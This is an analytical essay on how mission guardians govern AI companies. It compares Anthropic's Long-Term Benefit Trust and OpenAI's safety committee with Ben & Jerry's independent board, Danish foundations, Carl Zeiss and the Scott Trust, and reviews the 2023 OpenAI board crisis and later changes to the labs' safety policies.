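In 2023, Morley and colleagues wrote that a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could amend its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which they described as a failsafe against the trustees' actions. The required share would grow over time, as the company's technology became more powerful and a firm commitment mattered more. But *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The trust would be fairly weak if three large investors could reach the threshold, and strong if amending it took nearly every stockholder.

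In June, Fortune (2026) was still reporting that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The article covered research by the legal scholars Fried and Reiter, who consider Anthropic's guardian a better model than OpenAI's.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a writer called loops (2026) looked for the rule in the certificate that applied just before the offering and did not find it. The certificate allowed the Class T stock to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. This and the 2023 account can both be true, although they seem opposed, because the certificate protects the trust's share while the trust agreement controls the people who vote it. Stockholders who could rewrite the agreement would not need to change the share. Loops therefore concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which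 was then secret.

The terms of Anthropic's trust stayed secret until shortly before the share sale. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described them as undisclosed. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus four days later.

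Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This fits Popular AI's description of Class E, the employees' stock, as voting on "specified protections". The founders' 50.1% is therefore not enough without the employees. Overruling the trust may also not end it, because Class T stock has no expiry date. Anthropic has still planned for that stock's disappearance. According to KSL, directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

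The change from 2023 matters because different people would use an override for different reasons. Investors would most likely use one if the trustees were costing them money. The founders and employees might use one because they thought the trustees had misunderstood the mission, and they know far more about Anthropic's models than Bernanke or Stubbs does. But the trust exists partly to check the company's leaders. If those leaders can set it aside whenever they persuade their staff, it will be weakest when everyone at Anthropic agrees and everyone outside is worried. Many employees also own stock that would gain value from a profitable release.

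The employees' vote could also protect the trust. Founders who wanted to overrule the trust would have to explain why to many employees, some of whom joined Anthropic because of its mission and could vote no. But employees who resign in protest lose their Class E stock, and the vote that comes with it, if they join a competitor.

### The running case at each company

At OpenAI, the researchers' request might go like this:

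1. The Safety Advisory Group finds that the model falls below the risk thresholds, and Altman approves the release.

2. The researchers send their objections to Kolter. The memorandum does not give them a right to a hearing, but Kolter can put the matter before the SSC.

3. The SSC treats a possible catastrophe as a safety issue. It withholds approval and asks for tests that might show whether the added risk is 0.1% or 0.3%.

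4. If the answer is 0.3%, even members who count only living people would halt the release, because the expected loss of 150 exceeds the benefit of 100. If the answer is 0.1%, they have to decide how much future people count. Nobody has told them, so on this question the SSC really does interpret the mission.

5. If the company releases the model anyway, it breaks its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation's board can enforce the contract or remove OpenAI Group's directors, but nine of its 11 members would be acting against a board on which they also sit.

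At Anthropic, the researchers would first have to find out who decides. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on a release. The obvious body to approach is the board's safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, but as directors they must balance the mission against stockholders' returns.

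Suppose the full board takes up the question, all seven seats are filled, and the three directors elected by the general vote favor releasing the model. The trust's four directors can stop the release only if all four vote against it. If one of them sides with management, the board approves the release four to three.

The trustees could then remove that director and elect someone more cautious, and a second vote might go four to three the other way. They could not tell the new director how to vote, because a director owes duties to the company and must use independent judgment. They would also need to hear about the dispute, find a candidate and get the board to meet again before the launch. If the director they wanted to replace held the seat with the extra approval requirement, they would also need someone else's agreement.

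If a vacancy left six directors, the vote might be three to three without anyone changing sides. Under the certificate that applied before the offering, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei could have released the model even if every director the trust had elected voted to wait.

For an urgent decision about one model, the researchers would therefore be in a better position at OpenAI, as long as the evidence reaches the SSC. But if they fear mass unemployment, OpenAI's committee might have to debate its jurisdiction before it could look at their evidence. Anthropic's trustees would not have that problem, since they could look for directors who take unemployment seriously, but they would have to start well before the model was ready.

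## Mission guardians in older companies

Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust has yet had an open dispute with the company it guards. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a mission guardian for 25 years, and in the last five of those years its directors and its owner fought over boycotts, public statements and money. They mostly disagreed about whether a decision was part of the company's "social mission" or its operations.

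### How Unilever and the board divided the company

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign for causes they cared about. The consumer goods group Unilever agreed to buy it in 2000 for $326 million. *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact* (Clark, 2000) reported that both sides promised the activism would continue under an independent board.

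The main terms are in section 6.14 of the merger agreement. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the company's charity filed together with the independent directors, quotes many of them:

- The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. It could prevent the chief executive from acting on new products, product standards, marketing content or trademark licensing if a majority reasonably found the action inconsistent with that integrity.

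- Unilever had primary responsibility for finance, operations and anything the agreement did not assign to the board.

- Unilever chose the chief executive after consulting some of the directors in good faith.

- Independent directors held most of the seats and chose their own successors. Unilever could not remove one unless a majority of them asked it to in writing.

Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said the board was permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

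Unilever had residual control, since it decided whatever the agreement left open. It also controlled the staff, because they all worked for a chief executive it had appointed. The board could veto an advertisement, but it had no employees to publish one.

For two decades, Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever settled their differences in private. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a dispute from 2008, when the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. (Jesse Fried is a Harvard law professor, not the judge in the Manhattan hospital case.) By the board's account, it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and so conflict with the social mission, and Unilever backed down. Closing a factory is an operational decision, so the board's influence then reached further than the text of the agreement suggests.

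### The decision on sales in Israeli-occupied territory

In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told management to make a plan to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. On July 19, 2021, the company announced that it would not renew Avi Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. Zinger had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The announcement also said that the company would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". Unilever's chief executive at Ben & Jerry's had inserted that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position.

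Ending sales only in the occupied territories may not have been possible. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger probably could not have sold in Tel Aviv while refusing to sell in a settlement.

Several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever holdings under laws against boycotting Israel, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently handing over the Israeli business and the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's board voted five to two to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees voting no. A judge refused to block the deal that August because Ben & Jerry's had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. Ben & Jerry's and Unilever settled in December. According to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and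 Jerry's Israel boycott*, the settlement left the ice cream on sale across Israel and the West Bank.

### Mission or operations?

The board had a respectable argument that it had the authority to make the decision. The agreement lists trademark licensing among the matters on which the board could block the chief executive. The company's articles of incorporation describe a mission to eliminate injustices in "local, national and international communities". A separate license agreement required the board's consent before Unilever launched the brand in a country engaged in significant human rights abuses.

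Fried and Reiter think the board went beyond its mission. The agreement protects the "historical" social mission, and its 11 listed priorities concern matters such as sustainability, charitable giving and genetically modified ingredients. The articles also call the mission "nonpartisan". And in 2000 Ben & Jerry's had promised to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of these disputes.)

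The text does not settle the matter, partly because "operations" describes what a company does, such as licensing, manufacturing and hiring, while "mission" describes a reason for doing or not doing those things. Almost any decision made for the sake of the mission is therefore also an operational decision, and each side could truthfully claim it.

| Decision | Why it might be mission | Why it might be operations | What happened |
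|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the Waterbury factory | Harm to a local community | Manufacturing | Unilever kept it open |
| Ending Zinger's license | Human rights, use of the brand | Choice of markets | Unilever sold him the business |
| Calling for a ceasefire in Gaza | A history of peace campaigns | The chief executive's staff publish statements | Unilever blocked it, according to the board |

The agreement named nobody to decide which side of the line a case fell on. A federal judge, Lorna Schofield, came closest to an answer in 2023. A Michigan pension fund had sued over the fall in Unilever's share price, arguing that Unilever should have told investors about the board's 2020 resolution at once. Reuters reported that Schofield dismissed the case because Unilever had ultimate control over whether to carry the resolution out. On that view, the board could decide what the mission required,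 but its decision did not bind Unilever. The board was not a party to the lawsuit, however, so nobody argued its side.

### From blocked statements to an empty board

In the 2022 settlement, Unilever promised to respect the board's responsibility for the mission. It also agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Unilever had to consent to her choices but could not unreasonably refuse. It rejected her first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator ruled that this was reasonable. The arbitrator did not have to define the social mission, because the only question was whether Unilever had good grounds for refusing.

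The independent directors sued again in November 2024. According to their side's brief, Unilever had blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza in December 2023 and three more statements on Gaza within six months. Unilever's chief executive, Hein Schumacher, had meanwhile told Bloomberg Television that the brand had its own social mission board and "sometimes they give their views", as Fortune (2024) reported. The directors later added a complaint that Unilever had stopped a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 because the post named him. Unilever denies censoring the company.

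In March 2025 Unilever told the Ben & Jerry's board that it intended to replace Dave Stever, the company's chief executive. The directors say Stever's annual review had criticized him for giving in to them too often, while Unilever says he resigned voluntarily. If the directors are right, Unilever could weaken the board's powers without changing them, by showing the next chief executive that cooperating with the board could lead to removal.

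Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Within days, Magnum changed the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's to limit directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors left after refusing to sign a new code of conduct. By January 23, 2026, six of the eight directors had left, and the remaining two were linked to the parent company or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, whom the independent directors had nominated.

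The agreement barred Unilever and its successors from removing independent directors, but Magnum says it changed who was eligible and did not remove anyone. In a statement quoted in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, the company calls the changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". The directors answer that disqualifying them counts as removal because it has the same effect, and that most of them had served less than nine years anyway.

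### The ruling of August 21, 2026

Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors and the charity had no right to sue in the name of Ben & Jerry's. He did not decide whether a statement about Gaza belonged to the social mission.

The problem was that Ben & Jerry's was a party to the merger agreement but its board was not. The copy attached to *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022) lists a clause headed "No Third-Party Beneficiaries" in its table of contents. Somebody therefore had to sue in the company's name. The directors pointed out in their brief that only Unilever, the chief executive Unilever had appointed, or the board could do so. If the board could not, Unilever would have to sue itself, and its promises would be worthless.

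Castel acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its directors' power to sue. But according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, he found the board's powers "limited and outlined exhaustively", and they did not include suing on the company's behalf. Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. They might therefore regain their seats, though a court may not be willing to restore their influence. Claims over missed payments under the settlement can also proceed.

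In 2000, a spokesman for Ben & Jerry's told Clark that two directors would be able to sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. That right may have belonged to the two directors whom an investor group, Meadowbrook Lane Capital, was to appoint, whereas Castel's ruling concerned the independent directors known as Class I. Either way, 25 years later, the people who most wanted to enforce the mission could not do so.

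Suppose the AI company in the running case had adopted the Ben & Jerry's terms. A model is a new product, so the guardians could veto its release if they reasonably found it inconsistent with the integrity of the brand. Management could reply that release dates are an operational matter and release the model anyway. The guardians would have a decent reading of the contract, but they could not bring the dispute before a judge.

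### Fried and Reiter's argument for removable guardians

Many critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because the company needs money and investors have it. Fried and Reiter are more worried that guardians will do too much. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A goal such as benefiting society is too open-ended to measure, so a company cannot reward guardians for pursuing it well.

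2. If investors cannot remove the guardians, the guardians also have little to fear from a costly mistake.

3. They may therefore impose large costs on investors, whether or not this helps the mission.

4. The people who bear those costs will fight back with whatever powers they have, and may leave the mission worse off than before.

5. Guardians who could lose their positions would stop short of provoking such a fight.

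Investors should therefore want a way to remove the guardians, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They say that Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI both suffered "double trouble", meaning that guardians hurt or at least endangered investors and also defeated their own purpose. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and then had to take him back.

The claim about incentives is sound, because only Mittal's fellow independent directors could dismiss her for bad judgment, and they agreed with her. The evidence on harm is weaker.

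Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value over a very short period around the July 2021 announcement, but they acknowledge that it also released disappointing results at about that time. The news story they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices in the headline and reports a drop of up to 6%. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so a 6% drop is $9 billion, and nearly the whole loss could be the market's reaction to the results. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. That loss is even harder to interpret, because the longer period includes Unilever's failed attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The states sold almost $1 billion of stock and bonds, but other investors bought them.

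The boycott surely left Unilever with legal fees, lost it some goodwill and took up management time. To measure its effect on the share price, someone would have to separate the days after the announcement from the day of the results and compare Unilever with similar companies. Fried and Reiter do not report such a study in their account of the episode.

It is also unclear how badly the directors damaged their own cause. They wanted the ice cream out of the occupied territories, and Zinger can now sell it there forever. But he was already selling it there and presumably would have continued if they had done nothing. He also lost the English-language brand name. Directors who cared mainly about what the brand stood for might count that as a small gain, although these directors sued to stop the deal.

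Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians can override investors in pursuit of a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if the chance of a meltdown at any such company were only 30%, at least two of the three would melt down about 22% of the time. The sample also omits disagreements that never became public, such as the one over the Waterbury factory, and guardians are most likely to have succeeded in those. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians without a kill switch always fail, and they note that the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked well enough for two decades.

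*Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, explains the same history differently. It blames the structure for exposing a mission-driven subsidiary to an unchecked parent. Unilever could choose the chief executive, sell the Israeli business and, through its successor, rewrite the bylaws. On this view, the directors failed because they had too little power, and a kill switch would have made them fail sooner. This explanation fits Ben & Jerry's better than OpenAI, whose directors lost despite having full legal control in 2023.

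### What a removable guardian can protect

The running case shows the problem with letting investors decide when to remove a guardian. Counting only living people, guardians who hold the model back prevent a net loss to humanity of 50 units if the added risk is 0.3%, but prevent a net gain of 50 if it is 0.1%.

Stockholders lose 80 units of profit whether the guardians are right or wrong, so they have the same reason to remove them either way. Their anger is not evidence that the guardians made a mistake. Requiring a supermajority would make removal rarer but no more accurate.

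Fried told Gioino that guardians under threat of removal can push a company in a certain direction "but they can't go too far". That may be a good compromise at an ice cream company, but an AI company's guardian matters most when it would have to go further than investors would like. Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they do not claim to know whether society is better off with OpenAI guardians whom investors cannot remove. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can achieve much, since competitors without guardians will take the opportunities those companies give up.

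Their premises support only the weaker conclusion that somebody, not necessarily investors, should be able to remove a reckless guardian. A court could do it for serious misconduct, as it can with trustees. Anthropic has since moved toward an override by its founders and employees.

### Foundations that own companies

Fried and Reiter set aside several companies that look like counterexamples. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have mission-minded owners but no outside investors to override. Novo Nordisk and Hershey have outside investors, but Fried and Reiter think the foundation and trust that control them want much the same things as those investors.

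These companies are still useful for studying power. In Denmark, foundations that have no owners control many of the largest businesses. One of these businesses is Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of its shares but about 77% of the votes. In October 2025, after the shares had lost more than half their value, the Foundation wanted a bigger change of directors than the company's board would accept. Seven directors, including the chair, agreed to leave. The following month the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company.

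The Foundation got its way in a few weeks, without a lawsuit or an argument about whether the choice of directors was "mission" or "operations". But it was trying to revive a struggling business, a goal other investors shared, so the episode does not show what would happen if the Foundation asked the company to give up a profitable drug.

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied foundation-owned companies for decades. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), which he wrote with Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn, reports that Danish foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than others. A commonly cited estimate from this research is that about 60% of them last 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had earlier found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen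 stock exchange performed no worse than the rest.

These results are evidence against the idea that guardians whom investors cannot remove will usually ruin a company, but they don't prove that foundations make companies better. Founders tend to give foundations businesses that are already doing well, and an ordinary company can disappear because a competitor paid a good price for it. Survival also doesn't measure how well a company serves a mission, since a tobacco company could last a century.

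Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann also found that companies did better when there was more "managerial distance" between them and the foundations that owned them, for example when different people sat on the two boards. Their explanation is that a foundation board with some distance behaves more like an owner and judges the managers by results. This is relevant to OpenAI because most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance, not loyalty to a mission, but people who oversee their own work seem likely to judge it leniently on both.

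The German optics company Carl Zeiss had a much more specific mission than OpenAI's. The physicist Ernst Abbe created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 and gave it his shares in the business. Its statute of 1896 promised employees paid holidays and pensions, and limited senior managers' pay to ten times the average worker's. The foundation still owns all of Carl Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott, and its statute forbids it to sell either company. An employee denied a paid holiday could easily prove it, whereas a beneficiary of OpenAI's mission would first have to establish what "benefit" means.

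### The Scott Trust and *The Observer*

A guardian can have nearly every power and still divide the people who believe in its mission. The Scott Trust, founded in 1936, owns the publisher of *The Guardian* and exists to secure the newspaper's financial and editorial independence forever. It has an endowment of about £1.3 billion. The publisher bought *The Observer*, a Sunday newspaper, in 1993.

In September 2024 the group announced that it was discussing selling *The Observer* to Tortoise Media, a much smaller news company. Journalists at both newspapers objected that the sale would endanger *The Observer* and betray what the trust stood for. They went on strike for two days in early December. The trust approved the sale in principle the day after the strike ended, and the journalists struck again the following week. Tortoise took over the paper in April 2025, and the trust became a 9% shareholder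 in Tortoise.

The trust had the better reading of its written purpose, which names *The Guardian* but not *The Observer*. The journalists appealed to a broader mission of protecting liberal journalism, which many readers probably thought the trust had. The staff elected one journalist to the trust's board, but that member could not block a decision alone.

The dispute counts against the view that a secure guardian solves the problem of interpretation. Investors had no part in it. The trust could impose its reading because it owned the newspaper, and it could have done so even if the journalists had been right.

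### What made a guardian's reading hold

| Guardian | Ownership or votes | Its own funds | Control of company appointments | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's board | None | No, Unilever paid | Its own successors, but not the chief executive | Broad, with a list of priorities |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 77% of votes | Yes | Most directors | Fairly narrow |
| Carl Zeiss Foundation | All the shares | Yes | The owner's seats on the board | Narrow |
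| Scott Trust | All the shares | Yes | Yes | Narrow |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of shares, with special voting rights | Yes, but mostly OpenAI stock | All directors | Very broad |
| Anthropic's trust | A special class of stock | No share of profits | Four of seven directors, when all seats are filled | Very broad |

Control of appointments seems to have mattered most. The board of Ben & Jerry's chose its own members but depended on a chief executive who answered to Unilever. OpenAI's Foundation has much stronger control. Other stockholders can remove a few of the company's directors, but Fried and Reiter note that the Foundation can immediately fill their seats with people it prefers. Anthropic's trust is in between, because a single vacancy or an independent-minded director can deprive it of a majority.

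A guardian with its own funds can hire experts and lawyers and survive a long dispute. Unilever stopped paying the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in June 2025 in a dispute over an audit. The OpenAI Foundation is far richer, but its wealth falls if OpenAI Group's shares lose value, so holding back a profitable model could cost it billions. The Scott Trust, by contrast, can lose money on a newspaper without reducing the value of the rest of its endowment.

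Neither AI company has a narrow mission, but the wording of OpenAI's restructuring agreements may partly make up for this. Fried and Reiter point out that the agreements count "all actions and decisions" of the Safety and Security Committee's members as safety and security issues. The committee could therefore argue that any issue it acts on falls within its powers. That would give it the authority to classify disputes, which the board of Ben & Jerry's lacked. OpenAI could answer that the phrase requires members to consider only the mission when they act, but does not expand what they may act on.

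A guardian could also narrow its mission by publishing a list of the harms for which it would hold back a model. Management would then find it harder to relabel a dispute about biological weapons, for example, as a question of release dates. But the list of priorities at Ben & Jerry's gave Fried and Reiter one of their best arguments that the directors had overstepped. If the AI company's list left out mass unemployment, management would cite the omission the first time a researcher raised that harm.

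## Executives and staff: power without formal authority

Unlike the board of Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI's board could choose or dismiss the company's chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. Four days later the directors agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him gave up their seats. Employees and investors brought this about, although they had no vote on either decision.

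### Four days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Brockman quit as president, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

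Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on its board.

On Monday, OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported that the count rose from about 500 signatures to more than 700 that afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put it at 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of the day. The employees wrote, in a passage quoted by Data Center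 Dynamics, that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

### Could destroying the company have served the mission?

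The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the employees also accused the directors of saying that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Press accounts attributed a milder version of the remark to Toner, that allowing this *could* be consistent with the mission.

OpenAI's mission is that AGI should benefit everyone, whoever builds it. On a fair reading, the nonprofit's directors therefore had no duty to keep the company alive for its own sake. Many employees found this reading outrageous, and OpenAI's executives also read the mission differently. According to the employees' letter, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the executives had told the directors that resigning "would best serve our mission". A court would probably have accepted either reading from a board that had considered the matter honestly.

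Toner's reading was harder to apply than to defend in principle, because the staff planned to keep building AI at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no mission clause and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. A director who wanted to let OpenAI collapse would have had to argue that humanity was better off with the same people doing the same work at Microsoft.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. In a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm concluded that the board had dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

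The directors who commissioned this review owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI released only the summary. The most credible finding is that the old board was within its rights, because that finding did not help the people who commissioned the review.

### What witnesses added in 2026

The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit revealed much of what the board had left out. Sutskever testified that he had prepared a 52-page document about Altman's behavior at the board's request, according to CTech. Fortune (2026) reports that in a 2023 memo he described a "consistent pattern of lying". He and Murati had also discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", as quoted in Khaleej Times'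 *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman told the court that he disagreed with such descriptions of him, The Mendocino Voice reports.

This testimony makes the board's one-sentence explanation more believable than it looked at the time. It also means the directors had a detailed case in writing and did not share it. AI News (2026) quotes Nadella as testifying that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candor. Altman and Brockman were quicker to give their side. McCauley testified that directors heard the two were calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), though her account of the calls is second-hand.

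Even so, publishing the document might not have saved the board. Sutskever and Murati knew the complaints better than almost anyone, and both signed the letter. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Once most employees expected their colleagues to leave, staying would have meant working at a company with little money and few people, so signing made sense even for someone who thought the directors were right.

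### Authority and effective power

Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman. The dismissal took effect, and reversing it required another board decision. Altman later said in a podcast interview, which came up at the trial and which California Insider quotes, that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure".

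The staff's power depended on conditions that may not recur. Because of Microsoft's offer, employees risked little by threatening to leave. They also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Investors stood to lose their whole investment. Fortune (2023) reported that a venture capital firm was understood to have helped draft the employees' petition. If so, the petition was partly the work of investors, who, like the staff, had no vote on the nonprofit's board.

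The crisis is also weak evidence about what happens when a board interprets its mission, because the directors had removed a popular leader without explaining why, not ruled that the mission forbade a product. In the running case, they would be delaying one model, with management still in place and some of the company's researchers on their side, so employees would have much less reason to walk out. The SSC's two requests for delays, which met no pushback, fit this view. But directors who remember 2023 may ask for less than they think the mission requires, and outsiders could not tell.

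### Rewording the mission

Executives rarely need to threaten a board, because they interpret the mission every day while running the company, most visibly when they restate it.

| Date | Document | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Launch announcement | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing a financial return |
| 2018 | Charter | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
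| 2020 | Amended certificate | The same, and not for anyone's private gain |
| Tax year 2022 | Tax filing | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", without needing a financial return |
| Tax year 2024 | Tax filing | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| 2025 | Certificates of both organizations | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The loss of "safely" drew the most attention, but OpenAI had added the word only in its filing for 2022, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who compared the filings year by year. In its filing for 2016, OpenAI had promised to help the world "build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. It removed those promises in stages over several years.

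The edits to the tax forms changed which words critics could quote against the company, though they did not change the certificate. Losing the phrase about financial return probably matters more than losing "safely", because the agreements with the attorneys general restored a strong rule on safety but not a promise to ignore returns.

An executive can also change how people interpret the mission without changing its wording. For OpenAI's tenth anniversary, Altman repeated the mission and then immediately described the "tremendous benefits" that people already get from the technology. In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan by Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki that opens with electricity reaching American farms in the 1920s. Few people think that rural electrification went too fast, so the comparison suggests that benefiting people means giving them access. A comparison to nuclear power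 would have made the same mission sound like a reason for caution.

### Turning the mission into policies

Safety policies have more practical effect than speeches. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. When management in the running case says the model falls below the thresholds, it is relying on what people at the company decided earlier about which dangers count and how much of each is acceptable.

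The same people can revise that decision. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework's tracked risks, so a researcher who feared that a model could manipulate voters no longer had a threshold to cite. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It had made that commitment in its original Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a safety roadmap, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Changing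 the policy requires the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not the trustees' consent.

Companies need some freedom to revise such policies. The first versions were guesses about systems that did not exist yet, and a threshold based on a bad test can block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. But both companies loosened the commitments that would have burdened them most, and did so because of competitors. If every company may relax its safeguards once a rival has, one careless release could lead each of them to do so without violating its own policy.

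### Deciding what the board hears

A chief executive who cannot overrule the board can still control much of what its members know. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. But according to Piedmont Exedra's summary of her evidence, it relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. Toner has said the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

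According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she thought Altman was telling the truth, she said no. If her account is accurate, the safety board could have lost its chance to review the model without anyone openly challenging its authority.

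In the running case, management could tell the SSC that the model had passed every test and leave out that some researchers put the risk at 0.3%. The committee would then approve the release in good faith, having interpreted the mission correctly for the model that management had described.

One remedy is to give outsiders direct access to the evidence. In November, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have roughly the same access as an employee. They would help a board most if they could report to it without going through the executives whose work they check.

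### Google and DeepMind

Google has no separate body to guard a mission, though DeepMind's founders tried to create one. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014. According to a 2021 report in the *Wall Street Journal*, DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, such as the kind nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021.

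DeepMind had little to bargain with. It was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion debt in 2019. Its founders could have quit, but Google would have kept the computers and the research. OpenAI's employees could make a far stronger threat to leave because another employer was ready to hire them and the board had no money of its own.

Google's AI principles show how freely an ordinary company can reinterpret its commitments. In 2018 several thousand employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and had sought its independence, wrote a post with a Google colleague explaining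 the change. They cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

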